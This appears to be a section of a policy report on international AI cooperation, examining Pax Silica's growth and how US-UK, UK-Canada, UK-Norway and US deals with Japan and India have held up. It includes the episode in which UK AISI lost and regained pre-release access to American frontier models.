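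Pax Silica is the clearest test of whether a small group can expand. When it began, Durante, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, argued in *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Fortune, 2025) that a small founding group would make early coordination on sensitive issues easier. He saw the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, which had joined the first discussions without signing, as an "outer ring". He thought expansion would depend on whether the group developed practical tools, such as financing or common standards.

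Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025, and by August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). That is fast for an international agreement. It helped that signatories had to commit to very little, so the growth in signatures may not mean that cooperation has increased.

The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 was more specific, and only ten countries signed it at first. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) lists them as the seven founders of Pax Silica plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so the Emirates had moved from Durante's outer ring to the centre in less than a year. A small group can grow quickly around a vague text, but agreeing on something specific is about as hard for its members as for any large group.

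Countries could plan for changes of government by giving members of a network different levels of commitment. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed core, associate and observer members for the network of testing bodies. A new government that disliked the work could then step down a level instead of leaving, and a later one could step back up without new negotiations. But core members may share the most useful results only with one another, so associates and observers could remain nearly as excluded as before.

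Governments can also add duties gradually through a framework convention, agreeing a broad treaty first and detailed protocols later, as they did on climate change. Those that are ready can accept a protocol even if an election delays another country. Robert Trager and other researchers have proposed a stronger incentive to join, which Scholefield and colleagues describe. An international body would certify countries that enforce common safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the others. That could make a small group grow even if some governments disliked it, provided its members had markets or technology that outsiders needed, and a group without the US would have much less of both.

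Joining a small group early also gives a government more influence over its terms. The 18 signatories that joined Pax Silica after its launch had little chance to change the declaration, though the EU recorded its own understanding of it. A government that expects to join such a group at some point has a reason to do so while the text can still be changed, even if it can't promise that its successor will stay.

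## How well have bilateral AI agreements held?

None of the seven bilateral deals in the table had formally ended by early December 2026. But the US suspended one three months after signing it, and another did not help Britain when the White House reportedly asked American developers to keep new models from British testers. The deals without the US have run more smoothly, partly because the governments promised each other less.

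| Deal | Promised | Delivered by early December 2026 | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-UK memorandum on AI safety, April 2024 | Shared test methods, at least one joint test, exchange of information | Joint tests of Claude and o1 in 2024 and of Kimi K3 in 2026 | Either government, by letter |
| US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, September 2025 | Joint research, AI exports, staff exchanges between the institutes | Little; suspended in December 2025 and still under negotiation | Either government, with up to 180 days' notice |
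| US-UK AI and autonomy partnership, September 2026 | Defence AI that both countries can use, including for critical infrastructure | Too new to judge | Probably either defence ministry |
| UK-Canada partnership, May 2024, renewed October 2026 | Compatible standards, information sharing, technical exchanges | The renewal itself; a joint Five Eyes warning on cyber risk | Either government |
| UK-Norway statement, November 2026 | To "explore" work in six areas | Too new to judge | Either government, at any time |
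| US-Japan Framework Agreement | Work on critical materials for AI, among other things | Unclear | Probably either government |
| US-India AI Opportunity Partnership | "Pro-innovation regulation" and digital infrastructure | Unclear | Probably either government |

### The 2024 memorandum after the US institute changed

Neither the US nor the UK has withdrawn from their April 2024 memorandum. The Trump administration renamed the US institute and gave it a new mission in June 2025, and three months later the two governments described the partnership in new terms in the Tech Prosperity Deal. *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (White House, 2025) says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' work together.

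The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* gives the institutes a new shared mission "to promote secure AI innovation". They are to work towards best practice in standards and in metrology, the science of measurement, and to improve their understanding of what the most advanced models can do. They are also to exchange staff, a slightly firmer commitment than in 2024, when the governments undertook only to "explore" exchanges. The memorandum omits two promises from 2024, to carry out at least one joint test and to share information across all the institutes' activities. The word "safety" appears once, in the passage on nuclear power.

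The governments also said they did not intend the new deal to affect their existing agreements, so the 2024 memorandum presumably still stands. The new deal was still stalled when the institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, so they evidently didn't need it to work together.

### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Trump and Keir Starmer signed the deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology, and its AI terms cover much more than the two institutes. Science agencies from both countries are to run joint research programmes, on cancer and fusion energy for example, and allocate computing power to them. NASA and the UK Space Agency are to develop AI models for space missions.

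The two governments also intend to advance "pro-innovation" AI policy and to promote exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models" from both countries. In the White House announcement, Michael Kratsios mentioned only US exports, describing the US as "exporting its world-class tech stack".

*The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the deal, mostly in AI infrastructure. One follow-up between officials came on the day of the signing, when the US telecoms agency NTIA and Britain's technology department released a further memorandum, on the security of communications supply chains (NTIA, 2025).

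The AI deal would take effect only "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, the tariff agreement the two governments had reached in May 2025. The AI deal created no legal obligations and committed neither side to spending money. Either government could end it by written notice, and if they couldn't agree on an end date, it would lapse after 180 days.

The US suspended its tech cooperation deal with the UK without having to give formal notice. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* reported that officials confirmed the suspension in mid-December 2025, and that Kratsios wrote on X that Britain must make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before work could resume. Had the US given formal notice then, Britain could have held it to the deal, at least on paper, until mid-June 2026. Because the deal was conditional, the US could stop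 work immediately and still offer to resume it later.

### Food, taxes and online safety

None of the reported American complaints was about AI. Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025) cited concern in Washington over British digital regulation and food standards. Kirkwood lists limits on American farm products, online safety rules and digital taxes. British officials objected that the US had pushed for trade concessions outside the technology partnership, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025).

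The trade talks also covered other subjects. Peter Kyle, by then business and trade secretary, had been in Washington the week before to discuss whisky and steel tariffs and critical minerals (TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold*). The British side played down the suspension, saying it was "natural and normal" for countries to put their own interests first and that the two governments remained in "active conversations" (Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain*, 2025).

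The US stopped the deal after it had been working for about three months. Kirkwood recounts that talks resumed in February 2026 but made no headway on the digital services tax or online safety. Martuscelli (2026) reports in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* that Kyle still suggested in June that Britain and the EU explore a similar deal.

The change of British prime minister then worried both sides. Before he took office in July, Andy Burnham had suggested that he would enforce regulation more strongly and drop his predecessor's "tech boosterism". Days before he became prime minister, British diplomats sought to reassure Trump's officials that he wouldn't target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). This is one of the clearer cases of officials trying to protect a relationship from a change of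 leader, although Washington had caused the earlier interruption.

In August the Trump administration warned that its threat of 100% tariffs over digital taxes was "not a bluff", and Britain signalled that it might reconsider its digital services tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). The tax applies only to companies with more than £500 million in worldwide revenue and £25 million from British users. According to Politico, which Kirkwood cites, the government would replace the tax with "a global solution" once one existed, rather than simply scrap it. Campaigners have urged ministers not to trade it away.

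By late October companies had abandoned some of the investment they had pledged, and much of the British public opposed the data centres that the remaining investment would fund. Kirkwood considers the deal's future uncertain and doubts that Britain would gain much from it. Her doubt seems fair for the AI terms, because the institutes have kept working together without the deal, and it guarantees no money for its research programmes. Britain would give up a tax and perhaps some online safety rules in return for a statement of intent that the US has already suspended once.

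### A partnership between defence ministries

In September 2026 the US and the UK set up a separate partnership on AI and autonomous systems, partly to protect critical national infrastructure. It brings together the UK Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) describes the aim as trusted systems that both countries' forces can operate together, for example in sea lanes and airspace.

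This deal may prove sturdier than the Tech Prosperity Deal. The two armed forces have worked together for decades under many different governments, and nothing in the announcement ties the work to tariffs. But the deal gives British testers no new right to examine frontier models. The announcement came on 23 September, the day after Trump and Burnham met at the UN. The next day, Politico reported that the White House was withholding models from UK AISI. So the US was promising Britain closer cooperation on defence AI while apparently restricting cooperation on civilian testing.

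### How Britain lost access to new models

In June the US briefly barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the newspaper's later reporting, describes that order.

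Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The model is strong in cybersecurity and biology and has looser safeguards than Anthropic's other models. It goes only to approved organisations, all of them American this time. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that this was the first time UK AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's only public explanation was that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access "as quickly as possible".

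The Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a week earlier. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, made the same point when he wrote to Liam Byrne, the MP who leads the Commons committee on business and trade. In the letter, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he wrote that no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1, so Britain had not been singled out.

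On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan's summary, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Sean Cairncross, who runs that office, was reportedly also among the officials who told the US institute in June to pause its public reports.

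The timing was awkward for Burnham, who had spent the week in New York proposing a leading role for UK AISI in AI safety. An unnamed British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, but the government did not mention the request in its official statement. It stressed close work with Washington and called Britain "a world leader in AI security", according to Bloomberg's story in Business Standard.

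The US administration then apparently dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report on 11 October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, described a softer American stance on international safety work. It also reported that Trump's new AI task force had said two days earlier that developers must report security incidents. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

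### What officials confirmed

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations | Anthropic and the director of UK AISI, on the record |
| Anthropic did so at Washington's request | Some unnamed British officials suspected it; unconfirmed |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to make UK AISI wait for a US review | One unnamed American official and one unnamed British official |
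| The US dropped that request | The Telegraph; neither the Trump administration nor the two companies had commented when Reuters repeated the report |
| UK AISI is testing the latest models | Narayan, on the record |

The evidence for the request therefore comes from unnamed officials in both governments, who had little reason to invent the same story. The evidence linking it to Mythos 5.1 is weaker. Anthropic's wording about coordinating with the government is consistent with a request from Washington, but the company could also have coordinated because it had lost access to its customers in June and didn't want to risk that again.

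Narayan's announcement that UK AISI had regained access also left much unclear. He named one model, and it belongs to Google, which was not one of the two companies in Politico's report. He didn't say whether British testers had received Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express, ministers had never confirmed that UK AISI had lost access more widely.

### Who tests first

The American official who spoke to Politico gave two reasons. The administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received a new model. It also wanted to go first "because they're American companies".

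The security argument has some force. A model that can find software flaws is most dangerous in the weeks before the software's owners fix them, and each extra organisation with early access is another place it could leak from. But Britain has exchanged far more sensitive intelligence with the US for decades, and British testers report the weaknesses they find to the developer, which also helps American users. The argument from nationality applies to every model an American company will ever develop, however safe.

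The official also called this "our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the institutes' joint tests in 2024, though the official may have meant only the current administration. GPT-6 Astra may be consistent with the claim, because the US government reviewed it before release and British testers could have had their turn after the Americans but before the public. A rule about who goes first would then have delayed British testing by days or weeks. With Mythos 5.1, British testers had still not had their turn when Anthropic's American customers were already using the model.

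When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement might last, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit. He added that he was very confident because of "the conversations we've had". The Telegraph credited his lobbying for the models' return, and he gave some of the credit to a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had met technology executives. The models came back within three weeks of Politico's report, but the next American official to handle the matter may not feel bound by the lobbying or the summit.

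### Why the memorandum didn't help

Britain could not invoke the 2024 memorandum in September because the agreement covers what the two institutes share with each other, but UK AISI gets unreleased models from the developers, under voluntary arrangements with each company. The White House could therefore cut off this access by speaking to the companies, without breaking or amending the memorandum or telling the US institute.

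A stronger memorandum might have closed that gap. The two governments could have promised not to discourage developers from giving the other government's testers access to models, or to give a few days' warning before doing so. Courts couldn't have enforced such a promise, but a British minister could have pointed to it, and a White House official would have had to explain why it no longer applied.

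Britain has since put much of its effort into its relations with AI companies. On 28 November Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the Prime Minister's Office said he would speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI in the following days. He also offered developers independent evaluations by UK AISI. Good relations with developers are probably the best protection Britain has without a law, but they didn't stop Anthropic from leaving Britain out in September.

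### Canada and Norway

Britain's AI partnership with Canada has outlasted three changes of leader, the same number as the US-UK memorandum has. Rishi Sunak's government agreed it in May 2024, two months before losing office. Since then, Britain has had two Labour prime ministers, and Mark Carney has succeeded Justin Trudeau in Canada. The two governments renewed the partnership in October 2026, in a text published by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. They first described it as a partnership on the science of AI safety and now describe it as one on AI security.

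The renewal has three parts:

- The two countries will develop compatible security standards, so that each can recognise good practice in the other.
- They will share more information, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports.
- Their experts will regularly compare notes on frontier models, new risks and test methods.

Britain and Canada will also "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The US and Britain used the same word about staff exchanges in 2024, so after more than two years the Canadian partnership does not clearly go further on paper than the American one did at the start. The main joint product Britain and Canada mention is a June 2026 call for organisations to act on AI-related cyber risks, which they issued with the other Five Eyes countries, including the US.

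The statement with Norway, which Narayan and the Norwegian minister Torgeir Micaelsen signed on 12 November 2026, is looser still. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, the ministers "committed to explore collaboration" in "potential areas". In one, UK AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, would exchange good practice in testing, with help from the two countries' cybersecurity agencies. Another would link Norway's military AI centre to the same British taskforce that works with the Pentagon. The statement creates no rights or obligations and depends on "available resources", so either government could let it lapse without telling the other.

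The Norwegian case shows that a bilateral text can help two governments cooperate even when one has stayed out of the other's wider initiative. Norway's prime minister launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September, and Britain stayed out of it. Seven weeks later, the two governments still agreed to share test methods and look for ways to support each other's initiatives in larger forums. Britain is taking the same approach with the EU and plans to launch a digital partnership with it in early 2027.

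These European and Canadian deals have not come under serious strain, and neither partner can give UK AISI what it lost in September. Canada has Cohere but does not host OpenAI or Anthropic, and Norway has no frontier developer. The partners can compare test methods and warn each other of attacks, but when the model they need belongs to an American company, both depend on the same few officials in Washington.

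### Japan and India

The Atlantic Council describes the American deals with Japan and India as ways to strengthen American industry in the world AI market, in some cases with federal money. As described, neither deal is about testing frontier models. The Council covers the deals' aims but not their results, so it is too early to say whether either has changed what anyone builds or buys.

Both agreements date from Trump's second term, so neither has yet been through a change of American president. If they last, it will probably be because companies and ministries have come to rely on particular contracts. A later Democratic administration would have little reason to cancel an agreement on critical materials, and might extend it. The passages on "pro-innovation regulation" seem less likely to last, because they express one administration's view of what regulation is for.

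The US wants many countries to change their digital rules and taxes, and it might hold up its technology deals with Japan and India to get those changes, as it did with Britain's in December 2025. Japan and India may have some protection because they have more to offer than Britain in some respects, such as engineers and chip-making materials. That is a guess, since the administration hasn't yet suspended either deal over an unrelated dispute.

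### Pairs and groups under the same pressure

Bilateral deals have not clearly outlasted multilateral ones. The bilateral EU-US Trade and Technology Council is the only forum from before 2025 that has stopped altogether. The US then suspended its newest technology deal with the UK, its closest intelligence partner, within three months of signing it. The larger forums, though weaker, have kept meeting.

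Changes of government explain less of this record than might be expected. The US signed the Tech Prosperity Deal and suspended it under the same president. It also restricted British access to models and restored it within a few weeks, under the same president and prime minister. Changes of leader in Britain and Canada did not visibly harm their partnership. The change of administration in Washington in January 2025 mattered a great deal, but the two disputes with Britain came from decisions made long after the inauguration, about trade and about who should get access to American models first.

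Bilateral cooperation has done better than multilateral cooperation at securing the most valuable thing, access to models before release. The plan that ten countries and the EU backed at Bletchley made no progress as a joint effort, while UK AISI was still testing unreleased American models in September 2026. When Britain lost some of that access, it could argue its own case without waiting for nine other governments to agree on a complaint. According to NDTV Profit, UK AISI was ultimately given preference. The EU and the other members of the International Network have no known equivalent.

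That advantage comes more from Britain's position than from the form of its agreements. Developers want UK AISI's findings because it has the money and specialists to produce good ones, and American officials will listen to a close ally. If Canada or Norway signed the same memorandum with Washington, they would probably not get the same response.

Bilateral agreements are more vulnerable to trade disputes than agreements among groups. The US could tie a deal with Britain to farm exports and a digital tax because Britain was the only other party. It would be much harder to make the International Network's measurement work depend on sales of American beef in Britain, because the other members would have to either stop too or continue without the US.
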